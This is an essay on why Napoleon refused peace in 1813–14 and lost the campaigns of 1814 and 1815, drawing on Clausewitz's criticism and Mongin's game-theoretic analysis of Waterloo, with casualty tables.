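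A few days later the two men agreed to extend the armistice to 10 August and hold a peace congress at Prague. The congress never met in full session. Caulaincourt, the French negotiator, did not arrive until 28 July, and the delegates argued about procedure. According to Voglmayr, Caulaincourt told Metternich near the end that only harsh demands would convince Napoleon that Austria meant to fight.

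Austria sent an ultimatum on 8 August, and Napoleon replied the day after the armistice expired. Weapons and Warfare reports that he agreed to give up Warsaw and much of Illyria, but conceded nothing on the German ports, refused to let Prussia have Danzig and wanted compensation for the King of Saxony, who was also Duke of Warsaw. By then Austria had closed the congress, and it now declared war. The approaching deadline is a better explanation for Napoleon's late concessions than the news of Wellington's victory at Vitoria, which Walter Scott's early biography, *Life of Napoleon Bonaparte. Volume IV*, gives as the reason. Napoleon had known about Vitoria since the beginning of July.

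Historians disagree about Metternich's motives. Voglmayr describes three views: that Metternich sincerely wanted a negotiated peace, that he was buying time for Austria to arm, and that he was looking for an excuse to betray an ally. The second is the most common. Napoleon-Empire, a website on the period, goes further and says that Metternich only pretended to mediate. Voglmayr himself thinks that Metternich still hoped for peace when he went to Dresden.

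Metternich may have wanted both peace and time to arm, since Austria needed that time whether it fought or bargained. His sincerity matters less than it seems to, because Austria had promised to fight only if Napoleon refused the terms. By accepting in July, Napoleon would have forced Metternich to keep the bargain or break it in public. According to Weapons and Warfare, most historians, including French ones, have blamed Napoleon ever since for failing to use diplomacy to keep Austria neutral.

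### Frankfurt and Châtillon

After Leipzig the allies stopped at Frankfurt. On 9 November they gave a captured French diplomat, Saint-Aignan, an informal message that Napoleon could have peace if France withdrew to its natural frontiers. He would have kept Belgium and the German lands west of the Rhine, which revolutionary France had conquered before he came to power.

Napoleon agreed to a congress at Mannheim but did not mention the frontiers the allies had offered. *Memoirs of Napoleon Bonaparte*, by his former secretary Bourrienne, describes a note of 25 November in which Metternich complained of the omission. Caulaincourt, by then foreign minister, accepted the frontiers on 2 December. The allies had already decided to invade France and no longer felt bound by the offer.

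This offer was probably less solid than the one at Prague. Leggiere (2015), in *The Frankfurt Proposals*, notes that before Leipzig the allies had shared the aim of freeing central Europe, but each of the three eastern powers had its own larger strategy. Metternich had good reason to want a strong France as a counterweight to Russia. Alexander wanted to go on to Paris. The British envoy went along with the proposal, but his government would not leave Antwerp, the best base for an invasion of England, in French hands. Metternich also wrote that the allies should always be ready to negotiate, "but only negotiating whilst advancing". If Napoleon had accepted promptly, peace might not have followed, but the invasion would have been much harder to justify and Metternich would have had an argument against Alexander.

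The congress at Châtillon, in eastern France, opened on 5 February 1814, just after the allies had beaten Napoleon at La Rothière. The allies now wanted France to return to its borders from before the war of 1792, without Belgium. These terms left Napoleon on the throne, and Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, was willing to sign them, although Historydraft's *The Allies had withdrawn the offer* claims that the British wanted Napoleon gone for good.

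Peace was closest in the first week of the Congress of Châtillon, in February 1814. Napoleon had reluctantly given Caulaincourt full powers to negotiate, and on 9 February Caulaincourt asked Metternich whether accepting France's old borders would bring an immediate armistice. Alexander, who expected to be in Paris soon, had the talks suspended. By the time they resumed on the 17th, Napoleon had won a string of victories and withdrawn Caulaincourt's powers. In his counter-proposal of 15 March, Napoleon still claimed the Rhine frontier and a kingdom in Italy for his stepson Eugène. The allies closed the congress four days later.

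### Why he refused

According to Metternich's memoirs, Napoleon said at Dresden that a sovereign born to the throne could lose twenty battles and still go home, but that he himself would fall on the day people stopped fearing him. Metternich wrote this in 1829, when he had an interest in appearing to have foreseen everything, but Napoleon's worry was reasonable after Malet's near-coup in Paris in 1812.

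The argument that Napoleon could not safely accept peace explains his refusal at Châtillon in 1814 fairly well. He had sworn at his coronation to preserve the territory of the Republic, and the old borders that the allies offered would have left France smaller than he had found it. The argument is much less convincing for Prague in the summer of 1813, when nobody was asking for the lands that the Revolution had won and his own generals wanted peace. Refusing peace was also dangerous for him, as he learned in April 1814 when his marshals would not fight on.

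Napoleon also expected the allies to split, which was reasonable given the record of earlier coalitions. He told Metternich that Austria's new allies would desert it, and that Austria would not really fight. His spies put the Austrian army in Bohemia at 75,000 men, which was about right for May but far too low by August. But he did little to divide the coalition. In May he had sent Caulaincourt to make a separate deal with Tsar Alexander, who refused to receive him. After that, Austria was the only power he could hope to detach, and he would not accept its terms.

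The best defence of Napoleon's conduct is that he distrusted the allies. Metternich could offer peace only on the Continent, while Britain would remain at war and free to look for new allies. In Caulaincourt's notes, Napoleon asks why he should sign a preliminary peace that stripped him of what made him secure. He could not know that the allies would stop at four demands, and they had prepared a longer list. The allies distrusted him too, because they had watched him break or outgrow one treaty after another. Metternich told him that every peace he had made had been only a truce.

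Neither side could bind itself to keep an agreement, so a concession that weakened Napoleon could lead to further demands. But conceding territory he had already lost would hardly have weakened him. Russian troops already occupied Warsaw when he was haggling over it. By the time of the Frankfurt offer, he had lost nearly all of Germany except some besieged fortresses, so formally accepting the Rhine as France's border would have meant giving up little more.

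Napoleon's temperament only partly explains why he refused peace. It mattered at Dresden, where he threw his hat into a corner (four times, according to Metternich's letter to his wife) and preferred ruin to a dishonourable peace. He could also compromise. He took almost nothing from Russia at Tilsit, and in December 1813 he agreed to give Spain back to Ferdinand. But he usually conceded something only after he had lost the power to keep it, when he could no longer gain anything by giving it up.

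### The Treaty of Chaumont

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont on 9 March 1814, while the talks at Châtillon were failing. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to negotiate separately, and Britain promised subsidies to help pay for the troops. The alliance was to last twenty years, and if France attacked one of the allies after the peace, the others would come to its aid.

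In earlier coalitions, an ally who suspected that the others were about to make peace had reason to do so first. Russia and Prussia promised in April 1807 not to make a separate peace, but after Friedland Alexander settled first and lost almost nothing, while Prussia lost about half its territory. The four powers reduced both the risk of fighting on and the advantage of settling first by promising to protect one another after the war as well as during it.

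It is hard to say how much the Treaty of Chaumont achieved in 1814, because Napoleon abdicated less than a month after it was signed. The coalition had already survived Dresden and his February victories without it. By then no single battle could force one of the allies out of the war, as Austerlitz had forced out Austria, and this probably did more than the treaty to hold them together. The treaty's value was clearer in March 1815, when the four powers renewed their alliance against Napoleon within weeks of his return.

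### Could he have kept a large empire?

In the summer of 1813 Napoleon could still have offered to give up Poland, Illyria and some ports in return for keeping Belgium, Holland, most of Italy and his position in western Germany. The peace might not have lasted, since Britain would have gone on fighting and Prussia and Russia wanted more. But Austria would not have been fighting alongside them, and its troops gave the coalition the numerical advantage that beat him at Leipzig.

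More skill in battle could have helped Napoleon at Bautzen, where destroying the Russian and Prussian army would probably have kept Austria neutral. But he had won victories of that size before and had used them to impose treaties that made the losers want another war. Austria lost territory after Austerlitz and again after Wagram, Prussia lost territory after Friedland, and both were trying to recover that land in 1813. Another victory followed by the same kind of treaty would have postponed the problem, so his main failure was poor judgement about war aims.

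A more patient Napoleon would have had his best chance between Tilsit and the Spanish war, when Russia was his ally and Britain was the only great power still fighting him. He could have left the Spanish king on his throne and overlooked much of the smuggling. He would still have needed to convince Austria and Prussia that he would demand nothing more, and after 1807 they had little reason to believe him.

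## The campaign of 1814: brilliant victories in a lost war

Napoleon let the Frankfurt offer lapse, and around the New Year the allies crossed the Rhine. The campaign that followed in eastern France was the nearest thing in his career to a controlled test, because several limits that had hurt him in Spain, Russia and Saxony now mattered much less. He was moving as fast as he had at 26. He had about 70,000 men to direct, mostly between the Seine and the Marne, so few of his orders had far to travel. The people were friendly, and he could find food almost everywhere. If distance, overwork and hunger had caused his earlier defeats, he should have done much better in 1814. He did do much better in February, but the allies were in Paris by the end of March.

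Napoleon lacked men. According to Theatrum Belli's *Campagne de France 1814*, he had recrossed the Rhine with only about 70,000 exhausted soldiers and left tens of thousands more in German fortresses. France had almost no young men left to conscript, so he called up the classes of 1814 and 1815 early. These recruits, nicknamed "Marie-Louises" after the empress, had little training and poor equipment, though the veterans beside them partly made up for this. About 100,000 other French troops faced Wellington in the south-west. On the northern and eastern frontiers the allies had roughly 360,000 men: 200,000 under Schwarzenberg, 60,000 under Blücher, and 100,000 under Bülow and Bernadotte in the Low Countries.

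Napoleon surprised Blücher at Brienne on 29 January but could not keep him from joining Schwarzenberg. On 1 February the allies beat Napoleon at La Rothière, in snow and on ground so soft that he could hardly move his guns. History of War's *French Campaign of 1814* considers him lucky to have escaped with most of his army. The allies then separated again. Schwarzenberg was to follow the Seine with about 100,000 men, while Blücher followed the Marne. Sked points out that they kept to the principles of 1813, except that if Napoleon attacked one army, the other was now to strike quickly at Paris.

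### The Six Days

By the evening of 8 February, Blücher's army was strung out along 71 kilometres of road. Sacken led with 20,000 Russians. Yorck followed with 18,000 Prussians, Olsufiev with about 4,000 Russians, and Kleist and Kaptsevich with another 15,000 men. Blücher thought Cossacks were screening his left, the side nearest Napoleon, but they had gone.

Historians have argued over who left the gap between the two allied armies. The nineteenth-century Prussian historian Treitschke blamed Schwarzenberg for marching too slowly. Sked answers that Blücher's staff wanted to reach Paris by themselves and had broken off communications with the main army, as Gneisenau later admitted. Napoleon also helped widen the gap. According to History of War's *Battle of Champaubert, 10 February 1814*, Marshal Mortier probed Schwarzenberg's flank from Troyes on 6 February, and Schwarzenberg was so worried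 that he ordered a retreat, away from Blücher.

Napoleon left 39,000 men to watch Schwarzenberg and took 30,000 north. Gneisenau noticed the movement but took it for a reconnaissance. On 10 February Napoleon reached Champaubert, in the middle of Blücher's column, and found only Olsufiev's troops. Olsufiev chose to fight, hoping for help from Blücher, and was captured by evening. Napoleon now stood between the two halves of the Army of Silesia.

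Napoleon turned west against the leading half of Blücher's army. At Montmirail on the 11th he began with 10,500 men against Sacken's 18,000, but by four in the afternoon he had about 20,000. Yorck arrived late to help Sacken, without most of his guns, which could not move up on the bad roads. Napoleon beat them both and the next day drove them over the Marne at Château-Thierry. Then he went back east and on the 14th defeated Blücher himself at Vauchamps.

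| Battle | French engaged | Allies engaged | French losses | Allied losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champaubert, 10 February | 5,000–15,000 | 3,700–5,000 | 200–650 | 2,400–4,000 |
| Montmirail, 11 February | 13,000–20,000 | 23,000–27,000 | 2,000–2,100 | 3,700–4,000 |
| Château-Thierry, 12 February | 20,000 | 30,000–34,000 | 400–600 | 2,750–3,000 |
| Vauchamps, 14 February | 10,000 | 21,500 | 600 | 7,000–10,000 |

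The estimates differ partly because some count only the troops who fought and others include everyone within reach. For Champaubert, Napoleon & Empire's *Battle of Champaubert* gives 6,000 French under Marshal Marmont against 4,500 Russians, though Napoleon had his whole force nearby. For the Six Days together, Sked puts Blücher's losses at 15,000 and Chandler at 17,750, while the historian George Nafziger calculated that they may have reached 28,500. Nafziger's figure seems to include men who went missing outside the battles. The French lost between 3,400 and 3,800.

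Napoleon won all these battles with an army full of recruits, and at all but Champaubert he faced larger forces. He did it by reaching Blücher's corps before they could unite, much as he had beaten separated enemies in Italy in 1796.

### What the victories were worth

Chandler puts the losses at 3,400 French and 17,750 enemy troops. That ratio, about five to one, seems high enough to change a war. The next table shows these losses as shares of three different totals.

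| Losses as a share of | French | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon's striking force and Blücher's army (30,000 and 56,000) | 11% | 32% |
| The main armies on the Seine and the Marne (69,000 and 156,000) | 5% | 11% |
| All troops on the northern and eastern frontiers (about 80,000 and 360,000) | 4% | 5% |

In the Six Days, Blücher lost almost a third of his army, which would have been a disaster if he had been fighting alone. But the allies as a whole lost hardly a larger share of their forces on those frontiers than Napoleon lost of his. They outnumbered him by about four and a half to one both before and after.

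Even counting only the two main allied armies and assuming no replacements on either side, Napoleon would have needed six such campaigns in a row to reach equal numbers. But the allies did receive replacements, and five days after Vauchamps, Blücher was advancing again. According to Sked, he soon had 55,000 men, and troops from the Low Countries then increased his army to more than 100,000. Within a month it was nearly twice as large as it had been before Napoleon beat it.

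Napoleon had no comparable source of men. Because his recruits were raw, he had relied heavily on the Imperial Guard, the troops he could least replace. "The Young Guard melts like snow," he wrote to his brother Joseph in March. He asked Joseph to raise 30,000 men from the refugees and unemployed workers in Paris, told Marmont to look for ruined peasants who might enlist, and wanted to know what 600 soldiers were doing at Moulins, in central France.

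### Clausewitz's alternative

While Napoleon was beating Blücher, Schwarzenberg had started down the Seine again, and his leading troops were about 50 kilometres from Paris. Napoleon left Marmont and Mortier to watch Blücher and hurried south. He beat one of Schwarzenberg's advanced corps at Mormant on 17 February and another at Montereau on the 18th. The allied sovereigns became alarmed and asked for a ceasefire, and Napoleon hardened his terms at Châtillon.

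Most writers admired this double stroke and concluded that Napoleon had done all he could. In the chapter of *On War* on criticism, Clausewitz uses it to show how to judge a general's decision. He thinks that a critic has no right to condemn a decision until he can point to a better one, and that he must then show why it was better. His alternative here is that Napoleon should have struck Blücher again and pursued him to the Rhine. He gives four reasons:

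1. Changing direction costs time, and an enemy who has just suffered heavy losses is the likeliest to suffer more.
2. Blücher had the smaller army but was the more important opponent, because he was enterprising and drew the others along with him.
3. His losses already came close to a complete defeat, so he would almost certainly have retreated to the Rhine, where he had no reserves of any consequence.
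4. News of Blücher's flight would have reached Schwarzenberg's irresolute staff as rumour, and nothing else would have frightened them as much.

Clausewitz was convinced that the allies would then have retreated behind the Rhine instead of marching on Paris. He answered the objection that Schwarzenberg could meanwhile have taken Paris by saying that Schwarzenberg would never have thought of it.

Clausewitz's case for pursuing Blücher to the Rhine depends on whether Schwarzenberg would have retreated instead of marching on Paris. The nearest point on the Rhine was about 300 kilometres from Vauchamps, at least ten days' march for tired men, while Schwarzenberg's leading corps could have reached Paris in two or three. The allied plan also required him to march there if Napoleon attacked Blücher. Schwarzenberg's conduct during the campaign supports Clausewitz, however. He had retreated on 6 February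 because of one marshal's reconnaissance, and he retreated again after Montereau with far more men than Napoleon.

Sked thinks Schwarzenberg had good reasons for caution. Three monarchs were travelling with him, food was running short, peasants were resisting, and he had sent half his army towards Dijon because another French force under Marshal Augereau threatened his left. The American historian Gordon Craig, whom Sked cites, called Clausewitz's criticism of Schwarzenberg biased and second-hand. But whether he was timid or merely careful, a general with those worries would probably not have dashed for Paris with Napoleon somewhere behind him. Clausewitz's plan therefore probably offered Napoleon a better chance than the one he took, though it was much riskier than Clausewitz admits. A shorter pursuit might have slowed Blücher's recovery and left Paris open for less time.

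Clausewitz finds a similar fault in one of Napoleon's most admired early successes. In July 1796 Napoleon gave up the siege of Mantua and abandoned his siege guns to beat the Austrian army coming to relieve the city. He won, but Mantua held out for another six months. Clausewitz thinks Napoleon could have kept his 40,000 men behind fortified lines around the city and let the 50,000 Austrians try to break in. He believes this would have made a brilliant victory less likely but would soon have led to Mantua's capture.

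If both criticisms are right, Napoleon made the same kind of mistake in 1796, at 26, and in 1814, at 44, so it cannot be a sign of decline. He tended to choose the battle he was surest of winning over the result that mattered most. He had time to make up for this in 1796, but not in 1814.

### Laon, Arcis-sur-Aube and Paris

At the end of February Blücher was marching on Paris again, and Napoleon went after him. While Napoleon was away, Schwarzenberg beat Marshals Oudinot and Macdonald and retook Troyes. Napoleon fought part of Blücher's army at Craonne on 7 March without doing it serious harm, and on 9 March he attacked Blücher's main position, a hill at Laon. Napoleon had about 30,000 men there, and Blücher had roughly three times as many.

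Napoleon had sent Marmont to Laon by a separate road. Although the two forces were only a few miles apart, the officers he sent to Marmont got lost or were captured by Cossacks, and Blücher learned Napoleon's intentions from one captured message. That night the Prussians surprised Marmont's sleeping troops, took about 3,000 prisoners and most of their guns, and lost barely 300 men. Unaware of this, Napoleon issued orders for the next day that gave Marmont an important part. He learned of the defeat from men who had run away.

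This was friction in Clausewitz's sense, on home ground and over a short distance. But friction among his enemies then saved Napoleon. Blücher had fallen ill, and Gneisenau had to take over. According to Sked, a French prisoner told Gneisenau that Napoleon's army was much larger than it was, and Gneisenau recalled the four corps pursuing Marmont. Yorck was so angry that he tried to resign. The Army of Silesia did little for a week or more.

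Napoleon had still lost about 12,000 men on the march from Troyes to Laon, more than three times his losses in the Six Days. On 13 March he took Reims from a smaller allied corps, inflicting more than 4,000 casualties and suffering about 1,000. The victory was as neat as any he had won in February, but it did no more than those had to change the outcome of the war.

At Reims on 17 March he dictated a note comparing three ways to meet Schwarzenberg. The road to Meaux was the safest because it covered Paris, and a march by Sézanne to Provins would have tired his troops on bad roads. He chose the boldest route, through Arcis-sur-Aube, because he expected the enemy to fall back as soon as he appeared. Schwarzenberg had done so in February, but this time the allies had decided to fight. On the 20th Napoleon attacked what he took for a rearguard. He had about 28,000 men and found some 80,000 in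 front of him. He escaped across the Aube the next day.

Napoleon then marched east towards Saint-Dizier to collect the garrisons of his fortresses and cut the allied supply lines. He hoped that the allies would turn back to protect those lines, and at first they meant to. But they had captured letters that revealed his plan and, by the usual account, how poorly Paris was defended and how tired its people were of the war. On 24 March Tsar Alexander and his advisers decided to ignore Napoleon and march on Paris. They sent some troops after him to make him think that the whole army was following.

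Clausewitz saw that Napoleon was again playing on the allies' fears, as Clausewitz thought he should have done in February. But by late March Napoleon had lost at Laon and Arcis, and Blücher had 100,000 men and was in touch with Schwarzenberg.

Napoleon discovered his mistake on the 27th, when the allies were three days' march ahead of him. On 30 March more than 100,000 of them attacked Paris, which Marmont and Mortier held with about 40,000 men, and the marshals surrendered it that night. Napoleon got as far as Fontainebleau and wanted to go on fighting, but his marshals refused. On 4 April he abdicated in favour of his son, and within days he had to give up the throne for his whole family. His government fell within a week of losing Paris, whereas Alexander's had survived the loss of Moscow in 1812.

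### How much the odds explain

Napoleon was outnumbered by more than four to one, and if that alone explains his defeat, we can learn little about friction from the campaign. Sked rejects the view that the allies won merely by having more men. He says that official troop figures were unreliable, that the allied headquarters were full of rivalries, and that the armies often did not know where the enemy was, or even where their own allies were. His evidence shows that the allies could have wasted their superiority, and sometimes did, but not that they could have won without it. They made bad mistakes in February and at Laon and recovered each time, while Napoleon could not recover from Arcis.

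The objection is mostly right. Snow at La Rothière and lost messengers at Laon hurt Napoleon, but mud, false reports and Blücher's illness helped him at least as much. Without friction on either side, the war might even have ended sooner. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that friction defeated Napoleon, unless "friction" is stretched to include being outnumbered.

The campaign provides more evidence about the human-limits reading. The February victories support the view that scale and distance had held Napoleon back in 1813. But he could still be on only one river at a time, and whenever he left one, the marshals there lost ground. An equally able commander on the Seine might have held Schwarzenberg long enough for Napoleon to finish Blücher. But the two of them would still have had 70,000 men and few recruits against an enemy who could replace a beaten army within a month.

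The odds against Napoleon in 1814 were partly his own doing, because he had invaded Russia and then refused peace in 1813. In February 1814 he showed how much he could still do with his remaining troops, but by then even a victory as complete as Champaubert removed only about one in a hundred of the allied soldiers in eastern France.

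## Waterloo and the role of chance in 1815

Napoleon landed in France on 1 March 1815, after ten months on Elba, and soon faced odds much like those of 1814. The allied ministers were still meeting at the Congress of Vienna, and on 13 March they declared him an outlaw. They refused to negotiate with him and planned to invade France around 1 July, when the Austrians and Russians would be ready.

Two allied armies were already in what is now Belgium. Mongin (2017), in *A game-theoretic analysis of the Waterloo campaign*, puts Wellington's at 93,000 men and Blücher's Prussians at 118,000, against the 124,000 whom Napoleon led north. Together the allies outnumbered him by about five to three, but they were spread along some 140 kilometres and needed three days to gather at the centre. He meant to get between them and beat them one at a time. According to Mongin's *Waterloo et les regards croisés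 des interprétations* (2018), Napoleon then hoped to negotiate an honourable peace with a weakened coalition.

Clausewitz's study of the 1815 campaign appeared in English in 2010 as *Strategic Overview of the Campaign*. *What-If at Waterloo* (Schuurman, 2017) condenses it into 25 counterfactuals, statements of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened". Anyone who blames Napoleon's defeat on the rain or a lost order is also making a counterfactual claim, that he would have won without it.

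### From Charleroi to Mont-Saint-Jean

Most of the times below are approximate. Bassford (2010) reports in his *Introduction* to Clausewitz's study that Wellington had no hope of reading a true account of all the battle's details.

- 15 June. The French crossed the river Sambre at Charleroi and drove back the Prussian outposts. Napoleon gave Marshal Ney command of his left wing that afternoon. Wellington heard of the attack at about three, suspected a feint, and did not order his army to gather near Nivelles and Quatre Bras until almost midnight.
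- 16 June, from two in the afternoon. Napoleon attacked Blücher at Ligny, with about 63,000 men engaged against 83,000. Some ten kilometres to the north-west, Ney attacked Wellington's leading troops at the crossroads of Quatre Bras with about 20,000.
- 16 June, four to nine. General d'Erlon's corps of 20,000 was marching to join Ney when an officer from imperial headquarters turned it towards Ligny. It appeared there from an unexpected direction, and Napoleon delayed his final attack while he found out whose troops they were. Ney angrily called d'Erlon back, and he reached Quatre Bras after the fighting had ended.
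- 16 June, evening. The Imperial Guard broke the Prussian centre. The Prussians lost about 16,000 men, and another 8,000 deserted or went missing. The French lost 8,000 to 12,000.
- 17 June. Around midday Napoleon sent Marshal Grouchy after the Prussians with 33,000 men and 96 guns, by Project Hougoumont's figures. Napoleon followed Wellington, who withdrew to the ridge of Mont-Saint-Jean, near Waterloo. It rained heavily from the afternoon into the night.
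- 18 June. The French attacked at about 11:30, with 72,000 men against 68,000. Bülow's Prussian corps struck their right flank at about 4:30. Wellington's centre began to give way around 6:30, but held. The Guard attacked it an hour later and failed, more Prussians arrived, and the French army fled. About 50,000 Prussians had reached the field by the end. Grouchy was at Wavre, some 15 kilometres away, fighting the 17,000 they had left behind.

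### Where it might have gone otherwise

| Moment | What had to change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June, morning | Ney attacks while only about 8,000 men hold Quatre Bras | Ney, and late orders from Napoleon |
| 16 June, afternoon | D'Erlon fights at Ligny or at Quatre Bras | Message failure, then Ney |
| 17 June, morning | The French pursue the Prussians at dawn | Napoleon |
| 17 June, midday | Grouchy marches between the Prussians and Wellington, not behind the Prussians | Napoleon's orders, and Grouchy |
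| 18 June, 2 to 10 a.m. | Headquarters answers Grouchy's report at once | Soult |
| 18 June, morning | Dry ground lets the French attack several hours earlier | Weather |
| 18 June, midday | Grouchy marches towards the sound of the guns | Grouchy |
| 18 June, 6:30 p.m. | The Guard attacks Wellington's weakened centre immediately | Napoleon |

D'Erlon's wasted afternoon probably hurt Napoleon the most. Napoleon later claimed he had told Ney to send 10,000 men to Ligny, and that they would have trapped the Prussians. Clausewitz answers that no such clear and timely order exists, and that Blücher could have spared enough of his 80,000 men to deal with 10,000. But d'Erlon had twice that number, and he came within reach late in the day, when Blücher had used most of his reserves. If those troops had joined the attack, Blücher might have had no army fit to march to Waterloo two days later.

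Friction explains much of what happened to d'Erlon's corps, but not all. Clausewitz counts 48,000 men under Ney, including d'Erlon's, and excuses Ney because Marshal Soult, the new chief of staff, had sent him contradictory orders. Ney had also taken command only the day before. Still, once Napoleon knew that the unidentified column was d'Erlon's, he could have ordered it to attack, and he apparently did not.

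The eight-hour delay in answering Grouchy on the 18th was a clearer staff failure. Grouchy had reported from Gembloux that some Prussians were heading for Wavre and that he would try to keep them from joining Wellington. His message arrived at two in the morning, but Soult did not send a reply until ten. It reached Grouchy in the afternoon, when he was already fighting at Wavre. An earlier reply would have helped only if it had also been less ambiguous, because Soult's told him both to go to Wavre and to move closer to the main army.

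Grouchy's position on the morning of Waterloo probably mattered more than his refusal to march to the guns, the most famous mistake of the campaign. At about noon, when General Gérard urged him to turn west, the battlefield was more than 20 kilometres away over muddy lanes, and the Prussians were closer to it. Mongin thinks it unlikely that Grouchy could have won a battle that Bülow had also joined. To keep the Prussians away, Grouchy would have needed to cross the river Dyle early in the day and approach Wavre from the west.

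The rain is harder to judge, because it slowed both sides. According to Clausewitz, Napoleon let his troops start late so that the ground could dry a little, then lost several more hours forming them up in front of the enemy. Clausewitz believes that if the French had attacked at six or seven, Blücher would have found a way to come earlier too. That seems too confident, since Bülow had set out at dawn and was already struggling through the mud. But on dry roads Bülow would have arrived sooner, which would have offset part of Napoleon's gain from an early start.

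Napoleon had little of the Guard to spare at 6:30 because he had sent much of it to hold the village of Plancenoit against the Prussians.

Napoleon also had good luck. Clausewitz points out that Bülow could have reached Ligny twelve hours earlier than he did, in time to decide that battle for the Prussians, and that Wellington could have sent help there too. A fair counterfactual has to remove the accidents that hurt either side. If every order had arrived promptly and every corps had marched on time, Napoleon might have lost on 16 June.

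### What Wellington and Blücher decided

Blücher and Wellington had been trying to unite their armies from the start, though accounts that explain Waterloo by French mistakes tend to treat the Prussian arrival as an accident. On 3 May the two commanders had agreed to meet on the line between Quatre Bras and Sombreffe, close to Ligny, if Napoleon attacked. The plan failed on 16 June, mainly because Wellington had kept his troops too widely spread, and they tried again two days later at Waterloo.

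The Prussians' retreat on the night of their defeat at Ligny made a second attempt to join Wellington possible. Blücher was missing for a time after his horse fell on him, and his chief of staff, Gneisenau, directed the army north towards Wavre instead of east along its supply line. From Wavre it could still go home through Liège, but it was also within a day's march of Wellington. Blücher then promised to support Wellington, who by the usual account stood at Mont-Saint-Jean only because he expected that support. Without the promise, Wellington would probably have retreated again, and there would have been no battle at Waterloo for the French to win.

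Napoleon had reason to expect the Prussians. As Project Hougoumont notes, his belief that Blücher would need days to recover was strange, because in 1814 Blücher had often attacked again within days of a defeat. Neither weather nor a lost message caused this error of judgment.

Both allied commanders made serious mistakes. Clausewitz blames Wellington for worrying too much about Brussels. *On Waterloo* (2010) prints Wellington's 1842 reply, the only essay he ever wrote about the battle. On the 15th and 16th, Wellington's Dutch subordinates saved him by holding Quatre Bras, which his first orders would have left open. On the 18th, he left about 17,000 men near Hal, well to the west, throughout the battle. But after failing to unite at Ligny, the allies could fall back and try again, while Napoleon's plan required him to keep them apart every time.

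### Mongin's game

If Grouchy's men had been at Waterloo and the Prussians had not, Napoleon would have had about 105,000 men against Wellington's 68,000. Critics since Clausewitz have therefore treated the decision to detach Grouchy as a blunder. Mongin asks whether it could have been reasonable, given what Napoleon knew on 17 June. He uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

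The players are Napoleon and Blücher, and whatever one gains the other loses. Grouchy simply does what Napoleon orders, and Wellington waits at Mont-Saint-Jean. Napoleon can:

1. keep his army together and attack Wellington;
2. send Grouchy to block Blücher's road to Wellington;
3. send Grouchy in pursuit, in which case he catches Blücher only if the Prussians are going home.

Blücher can march west to join Wellington or go east to Germany. He knows how badly Ligny has damaged his army and can choose accordingly. Napoleon does not know, so he needs one plan for both cases.

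Let k be the probability that the Prussians are badly weakened, and m the probability that Napoleon, without Grouchy's help, beats Wellington when Wellington fights alone. In the simplest version of the game, the whole French army is certain to beat Wellington alone and certain to lose to Wellington and an intact Prussian army together. Suppose Blücher goes home if weak and joins Wellington if strong. The last column uses illustrative values of k = 0.4 and m = 0.7.

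| Napoleon's plan | Chance of beating Wellington | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the army together | k | 40% |
| Detach Grouchy to block | m | 70% |
| Detach Grouchy to pursue | k × m | 28% |

If Napoleon keeps his army together, he wins only if the Prussians have gone home. If Grouchy blocks the road, he loses to an intact Blücher but keeps him from reaching Wellington. If Grouchy pursues instead, he misses an intact Blücher, and Napoleon has to fight both enemies with only part of his army. A pursuit could destroy a weakened Prussian army, but Mongin assumes that Napoleon would value this less than the difference between beating Wellington and losing to him.

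Napoleon should therefore detach Grouchy to block the Prussians, rather than keep the army together, if the risk that the Prussians are still strong (m) is greater than the risk of losing to Wellington alone (k).

Mongin supposes that both players, Napoleon and Blücher, are cautious, so each chooses the plan whose worst result is least bad. Under further conditions on the probabilities and the value of each victory, Napoleon chooses to block the Prussians, and Blücher goes home if weak and marches west if strong. Neither can do better by changing only his own plan, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. On this account, Napoleon divided his army as a precaution rather than a gamble, giving up almost a third of the men he could have used against Wellington to guard against meeting both enemies at once. Such a precaution can be sensible and still fail, as this one did when Grouchy followed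 the Prussians instead of getting in front of them.

Mongin acknowledges several weaknesses in his game-theoretic model of the campaign. Grouchy had to make decisions of his own, so he should be a third player. The game also leaves out a Prussian retreat straight to the east, which Napoleon at first expected. Nobody reliably recorded Napoleon's spoken orders to Grouchy. Mongin infers from the game that a rational Napoleon would have ordered Grouchy to block the Prussians, then uses that order to explain why Napoleon detached him. He admits that this is circular, but thinks it acceptable if it makes sense of enough varied evidence.

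The evidence is mixed on whether Napoleon meant Grouchy to block the Prussians. In a letter dictated on 17 June, Napoleon sent Grouchy towards Gembloux and Namur, away from the road Grouchy would have had to block, but also told him to find out whether Blücher meant to join Wellington. Clausewitz argues that if Napoleon had wanted to block the Prussians, he would have kept Grouchy between himself and them.

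In Mongin's game, Blücher's army also moves as a single body. The real Blücher left one corps to hold Grouchy and marched to Waterloo with the others, and he could have tried the same against a blocking force. The game also omits Clausewitz's preferred alternative, which was to follow the Prussians with the whole army. Clausewitz thought Napoleon could then have fought at Wavre early on the 18th, and he doubted that Blücher could have accepted battle there or that Wellington could have arrived in time. Mongin shows that detaching Grouchy was defensible, but not that it was the best choice or that Napoleon gave Grouchy the right orders.

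### If Napoleon had won

Sked calls Waterloo "a mere postscript" to the campaigns of 1813 and 1814. He argues that even if Napoleon had won, the 600,000 men whom Austria, Russia and the German states had already mobilised would soon have crushed him. Philosophers call an "even if" claim like this a semifactual. To rebut it, one has to show how a French victory could have led to peace.

Clausewitz thought Napoleon had a narrow path to success in 1815. If he had crushed both Wellington and Blücher, he could have moved troops to his other frontiers and drawn on a reunited France, which would have given him a real chance against the odds. A smaller success at Waterloo might have caused hesitation and discord among the allies. Schuurman's summary presents this second argument tentatively, using "perhaps" four times in a row.

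The coalition had already survived a severe test that spring. In January, Britain and Austria had signed a secret treaty with royal France against Russia and Prussia. Napoleon found a copy in Paris and sent it to Tsar Alexander, who stayed in the alliance anyway. A defeat in Belgium would have hurt the British and Prussians but left the Austrian and Russian armies untouched, so it could not have forced Austria or Russia out of the war the way Austerlitz had forced Austria out.

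Defeat at Waterloo might have brought down the British government, whose subsidies helped keep the other armies in the field. But the House of Commons had rejected a motion against the war by 273 votes to 72 in April, and an earlier change of government had not ended the war with Napoleon. Pitt, the prime minister, died a few weeks after Austerlitz, and the next government, with the peace-minded Charles James Fox as foreign secretary, negotiated with Napoleon for much of 1806 and then went on fighting.

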